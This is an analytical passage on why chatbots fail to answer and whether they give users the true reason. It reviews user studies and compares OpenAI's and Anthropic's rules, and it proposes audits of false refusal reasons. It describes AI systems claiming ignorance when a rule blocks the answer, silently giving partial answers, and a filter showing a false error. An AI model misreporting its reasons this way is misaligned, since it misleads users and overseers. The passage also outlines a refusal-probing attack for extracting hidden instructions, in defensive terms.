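| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 |

The motive made almost no difference to satisfaction. People wanted the full answer even when playing the hacker, although the researchers could not check how well anyone stayed in role.

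Participants clearly liked partial compliance best of the refusals, even though it is a silent omission. The researchers define it as a reply that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, with no statement that anything is missing. Participants still rated it about as transparent as a refusal with a stated reason. The survey measured how transparent the chatbot *seemed* about what it disclosed, and people who don't notice an omission have no reason to mark it down. They did sense that they were getting a little less than a full answer. On the scale for how far the chatbot had complied, partial compliance scored 1.34 points below a full answer, and a direct refusal scored 4.18 points below.

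Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a way to protect people without frustrating them. That makes sense for keeping users engaged, but it is the worst of the four refusals for letting users know what they have not been told, because an IT specialist who got only generalities could conclude that the chatbot knew nothing more. A partial answer can admit the gap, as GPT-5's reply about fireworks did by first listing the details it would leave out. The experiment didn't test a reply like that, so it can't show how much of partial compliance's advantage would remain.

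### Rare and frequent refusals

All the refusals in that experiment concerned safety. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, looked at refusals that cite a lack of information, and at what happens when people meet several of them. Their experiment had 599 American participants and worked as follows:

1. The researchers chose 36 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. They left out politics and religion.
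2. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a true answer and a believable false one to each question. One question was whether American lawyers may lie for their clients, and the false answer said that they may exaggerate if it helps the case.
3. Each participant saw 18 of the questions. Depending on the group, none, two or four of them got a refusal, and true and false answers made up the rest in equal numbers.
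4. The bare refusal was "I'm unable to answer that question". Some groups also got a reason, which was either that the chatbot had not found enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information.
5. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. They also rated the accuracy of the answers and estimated how confident the AI was. They did not know that some answers were deliberately false.

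| Group | Satisfaction with true answers | With false answers | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two refusals, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four refusals, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four refusals, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals by 0.68 points when they were rare, though explained refusals still scored more than a point below false answers. When refusals were frequent, a reason added only 0.18 points, which could be chance. The two effects differed by about 0.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.8), so reasons did help less in the groups with four refusals.

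The repeated wording, rather than the number of refusals, may explain that. People in the groups with two explained refusals saw each of the two reasons once, while those in the groups with four saw each reason twice, in the same words. A repeated sentence looks like a canned message, so people may have stopped believing it. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to repeat the experiment with four differently worded reasons.

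The reasons were also untrue. The researchers had correct answers to all 36 questions and held them back for the experiment, so every refusal in effect withheld a known answer and gave missing knowledge as the reason. When refusals were rare, people were happier with this false reason than with none. Some participants may have doubted it, since a quick search would settle whether lawyers may lie, but the survey didn't cover this.

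People preferred false answers to refusals, but few of them can have been sure that the answers were false. They rated true answers about 0.8 points more accurate than false ones, so they noticed a difference. But the average accuracy rating was 3.5, which puts false answers at roughly 3.1, near the middle of the scale. Participants were therefore choosing a doubtful answer over no answer. The wording of the satisfaction question may also have counted against refusals, because it referred to "the AI's answer" and a refusal contains none. When participants were later asked whether they would rather get some answer than none, their average response was almost exactly neutral.

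The preference could still do harm. Nahar and colleagues warn that models trained on ratings like these may learn to guess. That would add to the pressure that Kalai and colleagues traced to benchmark scoring. Guesses also mislead people. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaate and colleagues in which AI-generated characters invented answers to 52% of unanswerable questions, and users accepted the wrong answer in more than half of those cases.

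Refusals had surprisingly little effect on how people rated the chatbot overall. Ratings of qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness did not differ significantly between the five groups. Average satisfaction across all 18 replies was 3.21 in the group with two explained refusals and 3.38 in the group with none, a small difference that was barely significant.

When a chatbot refused some questions, participants rated its other answers no more accurate than those of a chatbot that never refused. They were right in this experiment, because half of the answers the chatbot did give were false in every group. If a chatbot refused mainly when it would have been wrong, its other answers should be more reliable, and it might earn more trust over time.

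Interviews with users of a working product point that way. *Learning from AVA*, a 2026 study of a policy and development research tool built to say "I don't know", found that some users did read its refusals as a safeguard against made-up answers. The study's participants used the tool for its intended purpose and could see its citations, which may explain the difference. Some treated "I don't know" as a cue to rephrase the question. One said they would just use Google if it kept happening.

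One suggestion from those interviews was to replace "I don't know about this" with "I am still learning about this". The change would make the reply friendlier, but Gemini used nearly the same words in March 2024 when a rule stopped it from discussing elections. Readers who know this might trust the new wording less.

Reactions also depend on the person. Nahar and colleagues measured participants' need for cognitive closure, or how strongly they prefer definite answers to uncertainty. Those who scored high rated the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points better overall than the ones that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones, rating true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 for people who scored low. The users who most dislike refusals may therefore also be the most likely to be misled by a guess.

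### Marking or removing doubtful facts

A chatbot that is unsure of only part of an answer has options besides refusing. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested four of them on 148 employees of IBM, where both researchers work. Participants read ChatGPT-written biographies of little-known people, in which an average of 43% of the facts were wrong. Human checkers had already marked the errors. One group saw the text unchanged. The others saw it with the wrong facts highlighted in orange, the correct facts highlighted in blue, the wrong facts replaced by "[..]", or the wrong facts made vague, so that a move to Paris in 1950 became a move to another country in the 1950s.

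After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could check Wikipedia. At the end, they rated the system on five-point scales.

| Version | Belief that the system is trustworthy | Statements judged correctly | "I understood when it might be wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.22 | 78% | 3.26 |
| Wrong facts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 3.69 |
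| Correct facts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 3.37 |
| Wrong facts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 3.12 |
| Wrong facts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 2.97 |

People trusted the text more when the errors were removed or blurred than when they were highlighted, and they also judged more statements correctly. The higher trust was deserved, because the text no longer contained the errors. A real product has to estimate which facts are wrong, so it would sometimes delete true ones and leave false ones in place. The experiment can't show how that would affect trust.

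However, the two versions that people trusted most scored lowest in the last column, on understanding when the system might be wrong. With about 30 people per group, these differences were not statistically significant, so they are only weak evidence that hiding doubt makes a system more convincing and makes it harder for people to tell when it might be wrong.

While designing the experiment, Do and Geyer asked six people how the text should show a removal. One option was the note "text removed due to uncertainty". Most preferred "[..]" because they wanted to know that something was missing without being distracted. That mark doesn't give the cause, so it could easily look like censorship in a politician's biography, though it probably looks harmless in an obscure architect's.

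The model can also express doubt in words. Do and Geyer describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely too much on a model's answers and better at judging which were right. But in a 2022 study by Vössing and colleagues that Do and Geyer also cite, trust in an AI system rose when it gave information about its reasoning and fell when it gave information about its uncertainty. A company that looked only at trust scores would drop the warning, even if it helped users make better decisions.

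Phrases such as "I'm not sure" suggest that a chatbot lacks information. If it used them when a rule had made it leave out details, readers would probably conclude, wrongly, that it didn't know those details, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Whether people identify the cause

Some of this research compares people's judgments with a correct answer. Do and Geyer scored whether participants accepted true statements and rejected false ones, but those judgments were about facts in the text, not about why something was missing from it. Nobody appears to have scored people's guesses about why something was missing.

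Satisfaction is a poor substitute for that measurement. Nahar and colleagues raised it by giving a made-up reason, and the refusal that scored best for Zheng and colleagues was one that people might not recognize as a refusal. Such ratings, like Pasch's data, give companies an incentive to disguise a rule.

The missing experiment would cross the true cause with the wording. Researchers could build a chatbot that answers only from a collection of documents about an invented town, so that participants bring no knowledge of their own. It could work like this:

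1. Choose some dull questions, such as when a bridge opened, and some sensitive ones, such as why the mayor resigned. People's suspicions probably depend on the subject.
2. For half of the participants, delete the document that contains the answer. For the other half, keep it and add a rule that blocks the subject.
3. Give participants one of three replies: "I can't help with that", "I don't have that information" or "A rule stops me from answering that". Two causes and three wordings make six groups.
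4. Ask why the chatbot did not answer, first in the participant's own words and then as a probability that it had the information.
5. Let participants carry on for ten minutes. They can rephrase, ask about something else, search an archive that holds only the deleted documents, switch to a second chatbot that has the same documents but no rule, or give up.
6. Ask about the cause again.

In step 4, the true cause can't affect anyone's guess, since a single sentence looks the same whatever lies behind it. The answers measure how people read each wording. Suppose 35% of people think the information was withheld after "I can't help with that", 15% after "I don't have that information" and 90% after the sentence about a rule. These invented figures are enough to work out how well users would do under different company policies:

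| What the company's chatbot gives as the reason | Users who are right when it is withholding | Users who are right when it lacks the information | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true reason each time | 90% | 85% | 87.5% |
| No reason | 35% | 65% | 50% |
| Always a lack of information | 15% | 85% | 50% |

If a company uses the same wording for both causes, the average is 50% whatever the wording, for the same reason that an ambiguous message should leave a reader's estimate where it was. But the average doesn't show that, under the last policy, 85% of the people who ran into a rule would believe there was none. The 35% figure would be useful because it would show how suspicious people are when a reply gives no hint of the cause.

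The true cause of the non-answer begins to matter in step 5. A chatbot with a rule about the mayor would decline every question about the mayor, while one that lacked a single document would answer the others. Participants who noticed this pattern could work out the true cause even if the chatbot's explanation was misleading. Their next step would also show which cause they believed, since the archive helps only if a document is missing and the second chatbot helps only if there is a rule. Someone told "I don't have that information" might give up when the second chatbot would have answered at once, and a satisfaction score would not record that the wrong explanation kept them from the answer.

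With 600 people, about as many as Nahar and colleagues recruited, each of the six groups would have 100 members, and chance could move each percentage by up to about 10 points either way. The study could still detect large differences like those in the invented example. Two of the groups would receive a false reason, so the researchers would have to tell participants the truth afterwards. Without those groups, the researchers couldn't learn whether people recognize a false reason.

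## Ways to show why information is absent

Developers could start giving true reasons without waiting for that experiment. For decades, web servers, public-records offices and search engines have had to tell people why something is missing, and they use different replies for information they don't have and information they withhold.

### What older systems tell people

When a web server doesn't deliver a page, it sends a three-digit code for the reason. A 404 ("Not Found") means the server found no such page, and a 403 ("Forbidden") means it refuses the request. In 2016 the engineers who set internet standards added 451 for pages that a site blocks because of a legal demand. Under the standard, the site should explain who made the demand, under which law, and whom it affects. A visitor who sees a 404 can check the address, one who sees a 403 can ask for access, and one who sees a 451 can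 look up the legal demand.

Error codes show why a web page is unavailable only if the people who run the site use them honestly. The web's standards let a site send a 404 ("not found") instead of a 403 ("forbidden") to hide that a page exists. The code-sharing site GitHub does this for private projects, so a stranger can't tell a private project from one that never existed. A chatbot could likewise say "I don't have that information" to hide that it does.

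Under US freedom-of-information law, an agency can reply that it has no matching records, that it has them but one of nine exemptions applies, or that it can neither confirm nor deny that they exist. The CIA made the last reply famous in the 1970s, when a journalist asked about the Glomar Explorer, a ship the agency had used to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. Agencies need this reply when answering "exempt" would reveal the secret. If the police answered "no records" about everyone they were not investigating and "exempt" about everyone they were, suspects could learn they were under investigation by asking. The reply works only if an agency also uses it when it has no records, and Britain's information regulator advises public bodies to do so.

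US agencies may respond to requests for a few kinds of law-enforcement and intelligence records as if the records did not exist. Since 2012, the Justice Department has told agencies to include a standard notice about these exceptions in their replies to all requesters, even those asking for unrelated records. A "no records" reply can still mislead, but everyone who gets one at least knows from the notice that exceptions exist.

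Google's search engine shows notices both when it has withheld results and when reliable ones may not exist yet. When it removes a result over a copyright complaint, it puts a notice on the results page, often with a link to the complaint. For privacy removals in Europe, a notice on only the affected searches would draw attention to the people who had asked for privacy, so from 2014 Google showed one for most searches for a person's name, whether or not it had removed anything. In 2021 it began to warn people that "these results are changing quickly" when a topic was so new that reliable sources might not have covered it.

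The European Union's Digital Services Act has the most detailed rules. An online platform that removes or demotes a user's post must tell that user the facts behind the decision, which law or clause in its terms the post broke, whether software made the decision, and how to appeal. Platforms also send these statements to a public database. The duty covers material that users provide, so it doesn't clearly extend to a chatbot's refusals. Platforms also give the reasons to the post's author, not to the readers who can't find the post. But a chatbot company could adopt most of these requirements unchanged.

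### Five messages for one question

Suppose again that a voter asks a chatbot in early December 2026 who won a state legislative seat on November 3. A short message could give the true reason in each of these five cases:

| Cause | Message | Who should supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The vote took place after the training data ended, and the product has no search tool | "I have no information about this race. My training data ends in June 2026, and I can't search the web here." | The model, using a date from the system prompt |
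| The model has some information but is not confident enough | "I'm not sure who won, so I won't guess. The state election office publishes the results." | The model |
| The product has a search tool but did not use it | "I haven't checked the web for this. Would you like me to?" | The interface, using its record of searches |
| The company that runs the service has told the model not to discuss elections | "This service doesn't answer questions about elections. The state election office or another chatbot can." | The model, in words the company has written |
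| A filter stopped the reply | "An automatic filter stopped this reply. Filters make mistakes, and you can report this one." | The filter's software |

The messages make three basic statements: "I have no information", "I have not checked" and "I won't provide this". None of them uses "I can't help with that". That reply would be true in all five cases, so the voter had to guess which one applied. "Can't" appears only once, for the missing search tool, where it describes a real inability.

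"I have no information" is a strong claim, and models are often wrong about what they have learned, as GPT-5 was in the FinDendro benchmark. The claim is safe for the November election because the date alone shows that the model has no information about it. For an older or more obscure fact, "I'm not sure" is better, since it describes the model's confidence without making a claim about what was in its training text.

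Information can also be absent for more than one reason. A filter might block a question about an election that the model has never learned about. The filter's message would be true, but a voter who responded by trying a chatbot with fewer rules might get only a guess, or no answer at all. It would be better to add that the model's data end in June, so that the voter knows to look for a source with current results.

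### Which part of the system knows the cause

Some causes of missing information leave a record. The product's software can log whether a search ran and which pages it opened, a filter can log what it stopped, and whoever wrote the system prompt can read it. But gaps in the model's knowledge and refusals it learned in post-training leave no record, because both are only tendencies in how the model continues a text. A reason taken from a log can therefore be stated as fact, while the model's own account of its knowledge or refusals is always an estimate.

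| Option | What it needs | What the user learns | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate wordings for the three situations | Training on cases whose cause the developer knows | Whether to search, wait or go elsewhere | The model picks the wrong one |
| A visible cutoff and search status | The developer's date and a log of searches | Whether the answer could be in the model at all | One date hides gaps in particular subjects |
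| Automatic search on time-sensitive questions | A way to recognize them | Usually the answer itself | Unexpected news does not look time-sensitive |
| Reason labels | A report from each component that can stop a reply | Which component acted, and under what kind of rule | Refusals learned in training have no component to report them |
| Notices of partial answers | A model that keeps track of what it leaves out | That more exists than the reply contains | The model omits something without registering it |
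| Public logs of rule changes | A company willing to publish them promptly | When a rule began and what it covers | A log cannot explain a single reply |

ChatGPT already partly shows whether it has searched the web. According to OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, users can check for a search icon in the box where they type, or look for web sources in the response. But the icon shows only that search is available, and ChatGPT may not use it. A line under each reply, such as "No web search; training data to June 2026", would be clearer. The interface should take the date from the developer, because models' own answers tend to be too early. It should be the date for the model that wrote the reply, which may not be the one the user chose.

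A search can also run and find nothing usable, which none of the five messages covers. OpenAI lists paywalls, technical faults and robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages of a website to leave alone, as possible causes. The website is then blocking the chatbot's access, so a message such as "I found a page but couldn't open it" would correctly direct the user there.

Automatic search is the best of the six options when it works, because the user gets an answer and needs no explanation. It fails on surprises like the capture of Nicolás Maduro, and the status line matters most in those cases. For events of the past few hours, a chatbot could show a warning like Google's that results are changing quickly, since even a successful search may return a story that is partly wrong.

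Reason labels are the closest counterpart to web codes. A useful label would have four parts: the component that acted, a broad category such as "biology" or "elections", whether the developer or the operator set the rule, and what the user can do next. The label has to come from the component that acted, because the model has no record of what a filter did. Anthropic shows a label of this kind when a filter moves a conversation from Claude Fable to another model. Alibaba's Qwen chatbot showed an "issue connecting" message after a filter had deleted a correct answer. That message also came from the interface, so a label can come from the right source and still give a false reason.

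When a model refuses because of its training, no other component can label the reason. The developer can train the model to choose a label itself. UA-Bench's results suggest that models can learn to do this, although leading models do it poorly and the benchmark has no category for rules. Such a label should look different from one based on a log, perhaps by reading "the model's best guess at the reason".

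A partial answer needs to show where something is missing. When a US agency releases a document with deletions, the law normally requires it to show how much it deleted at each place and which exemption it applied. A chatbot could similarly end a section on car theft with a one-line notice such as "I've left out how to bypass particular locks".

Users can learn things from a log of rule changes that they can't learn from any single message. In July 2024, Meta took 17 days to explain publicly why its chatbot would not discuss the shooting at Donald Trump's rally. A log entry made on the first day, with the subject, the reason and a review date, would have been available when people began posting screenshots. A log would have been less useful for Google's trouble with the 2020 election, because Google said that a check had failed and nobody had changed a rule. A log with no entry for that week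 would have supported Google's explanation, but only for people who trusted the company to keep the log complete.

Parts of such a log exist. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that the company publishes versions of its rules for models on GitHub, with a list of changes. Anthropic publishes system prompts, while other labs keep theirs private, according to Lawfare. Neither the published rules nor the prompts cover filters, the part most likely to change overnight. The entries can also be vague. In OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the entry for August 18 names a few revisions and then mentions "a few other small changes and copy edits". When OpenAI revised the same rules again in October, Mowshowitz (2026) used a separate document comparing the two versions to write *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

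### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. The current version, announced on October 29, 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the rules under five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". OpenAI had added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August.

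The Spec also contains commitments by the company. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promised users of its own consumer products "transparency into the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior". It encouraged other businesses that build on its models to do the same but did not require it. Mowshowitz found these commitments unchanged in October 2026 and judged the new Spec similar to the old one overall, though OpenAI had reworded a good deal of it.

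The 2025 version is specific about refusals. It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and the disclosure of confidential information. The examples show how this should work:

- A business has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should mention that it can't answer in miles and then give the figure in kilometers. If it gave kilometers without comment, it would mislead the user.
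- OpenAI has told the model never to use the word "delve", and a user asks whether its instructions include that word. The model should decline to answer. "No" would be a lie, and "yes" would reveal the instruction.
- A user lists the steps for mixing three chemicals and asks whether the model knows of an application. The mixture is a chemical weapon. The model should reply that it is "not aware of any such applications".

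In the metric example, the model tells the user that its answer is partial. More generally, the model should not silently follow an instruction that significantly changes a reply if this would mislead the user, unless the instruction's author has marked it as confidential. The reply about "delve" resembles the CIA's. OpenAI notes that the model would have refused even if the word had not been in its instructions, so the user cannot tell from the refusal whether it was.

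In the chemical example, by contrast, the model has the information but is not allowed to share it, yet the approved reply claims not to know. OpenAI's general rule for such cases was to answer "as if it did not know the information in the first place". The company described these prompts as extremely unlikely in normal use, which is fair for chemical weapons. In a more ordinary approved example, a business has built a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and wants to hide this, so when a user asks, Fred replies that it isn't sure. Many businesses might want to conceal their supplier, and a customer cannot tell that Fred's "I'm not sure" comes from an instruction.

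Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's statement of how its models should think and act, says Claude should tell users what it won't help with, even if it doesn't explain why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. Businesses that deploy Claude can't switch this off. They may have it keep the underlying model private, but Claude should not deny being Claude. It also shouldn't present a deliberately weakened answer as a full one, which is what Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard amounted to for two days in June 2026. The document's general standard of honesty is stricter than most people's, and Claude "should not even tell white lies", as quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*.

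Anthropic's rule is better for users. A user who knows that a chatbot is refusing to answer has enough information to decide whether to look elsewhere, and admitting the refusal does the company little harm. OpenAI's rule protects secrets more completely, but it makes every "I don't know" a little less reliable.

OpenAI added a rule in October 2026 that could help if the company applied it more widely. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model may not claim that it has saved, deleted or forgotten something about a user unless it knows this to be true. The same principle would forbid a model to blame missing information on its cutoff, a copyright problem or the length of a text without any basis.

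Published rules describe a goal that models don't always meet. OpenAI acknowledges that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as KIberblick points out. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Spec.

### Objections to giving a reason

Giving a reason for a refusal can confirm that dangerous information exists, but the existence of dangerous virology or software vulnerabilities is no secret, and labeling a blocked question "biology" reveals almost nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, without giving the methods. It is harder to give a safe reason when the user already has a guess and wants to know if it is right, as in the question about the three chemicals. The chatbot could still truthfully say, "I don't confirm or rule out recipes of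 this kind." As with police records, it would have to give the same reply about harmless recipes, so some chemistry students would go without an answer. For a small class of very dangerous questions, that is probably better than teaching a model to pretend not to know.

Another worry is that stating reasons helps people map the rules and get around them. OpenAI notes that even a refusal without a reason reveals one bit of information, and that a patient user could reconstruct a secret instruction by guessing each next word and watching for a refusal. If the user can ask whether the next word is in one half of a 10,000-word list, and keep halving the list, 14 questions will find it, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384. A 20-word instruction would take at most 280 questions. But this attack works without any stated reason. It relies on the model refusing only when the guess is right, so the defense is to refuse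 all such questions in the same way.

Labels give attackers some information. A label with eight possible categories carries at most three bits, because 2³ is 8, and shows someone whose request was blocked which filter to work around. Broad categories limit the damage. The label "Biology" is safe enough, but one that quoted the phrase that set off the filter would show attackers how to avoid it. OpenAI notes that a detailed policy against revealing hazards may itself contain hazards, which is a good reason to keep the policy's text private but not to hide its existence.

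A reason can also sound like an accusation. A student who asks about a virus for homework and reads "blocked: biological weapons" may feel like a suspect. The wording causes most of this. "Your request violates our policy" puts the focus on the person. The company could describe the filter instead, as in "our biology filter stopped this reply, and it often catches harmless questions", which is more accurate if the company knows that false alarms are common. A broad label such as "biology" also helps because it doesn't suggest wrongdoing.

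The strongest objection to giving a reason is that a false one is worse than none. A voter who reads only "no answer available" still has two possibilities in mind and may check both. If the message gives the training cutoff as the reason when a rule actually blocked the answer, the voter might wait for a newer model that will have the same rule. This is a good argument against letting models guess the reason, but not against a label that a filter generates from its own log. Where there is no log, the system can leave the reason out.

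That leaves the reply "I won't help with this and can't say why". It makes clear that the problem isn't missing knowledge, reveals no details, and gives no reason that could be false. But "can't say why" is ambiguous in the same way as "can't help". The model might have been told to keep the reason secret, or it might not know why it is declining. "I'm not allowed to say why" and "I don't know why" would separate the two, and a developer who wants honest refusals should train the model on both.

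### Counting false reasons

Satisfaction scores can't show whether any of this works, since explanations can please people even when they are untrue. The direct measure is to take a large number of non-answers, establish the true cause of each, and compare it with the stated one. A developer, or an auditor with access to the product, could find the true cause like this:

1. Run the question again in a test copy with the filters off and any restrictions removed from the system prompt. Leave the search tool as it was. If a correct answer appears, the cause was withholding.
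2. If not, make the system search. If a correct answer appears now, it had not checked.
3. If there is still no correct answer, count the cause as missing knowledge.

Each step needs several runs because chance affects the replies. Testers cannot simply switch off refusals that the model learned in training, so to detect these refusals they have to reword the question or compare it with a matched neutral one.

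Suppose an auditor sorts 1,000 non-answers this way and gets the following invented results:

| True cause | "I have no information" | "I have not checked" | "I won't provide this" | No reason given | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | **400** | 20 | 30 | 50 | 500 |
| Search did not run | 90 | **80** | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Withholding | 60 | 0 | **150** | 90 | 300 |
| Total | 550 | 100 | 190 | 160 | 1,000 |

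The bold figures are true reasons, 630 in all. Another 160 replies gave no reason, which leaves 210 false ones. The rate of false reasons is therefore

210 / (1,000 − 160) = 25%

and the rate of missing reasons is 160 / 1,000, or 16%. An auditor has to report both. If the company stopped giving any reason when it withheld something, 150 of the remaining 630 stated reasons would be false. The first rate would improve slightly, to 24%, although no user would ever learn of a rule. The second would rise to 37%, because 370 replies would now lack a reason.

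The chatbot gave a false reason in 50 of 500 cases of missing knowledge (10%), 60 of 300 cases of withholding (20%), and 100 of 200 cases where the search did not run (50%). This last fault is also the easiest to fix, since the software records every search and could add the right message itself.

A user reads the table by column. The chatbot claimed to have no information in 550 replies, and in 60 of them, or about 11%, it was concealing a rule. That share depends on the subject. If 1,000 non-answers about a politically sensitive topic included 800 due to withholding and 100 due to each of the other causes, and the chatbot made mistakes at the same rates as before, it would claim to have no information in 80 cases of missing knowledge, 45 cases where the search did not run and 160 cases of withholding. It would then be concealing a rule in 160 of those 285 replies, or 56%, so an auditor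 should publish a separate table for each subject.
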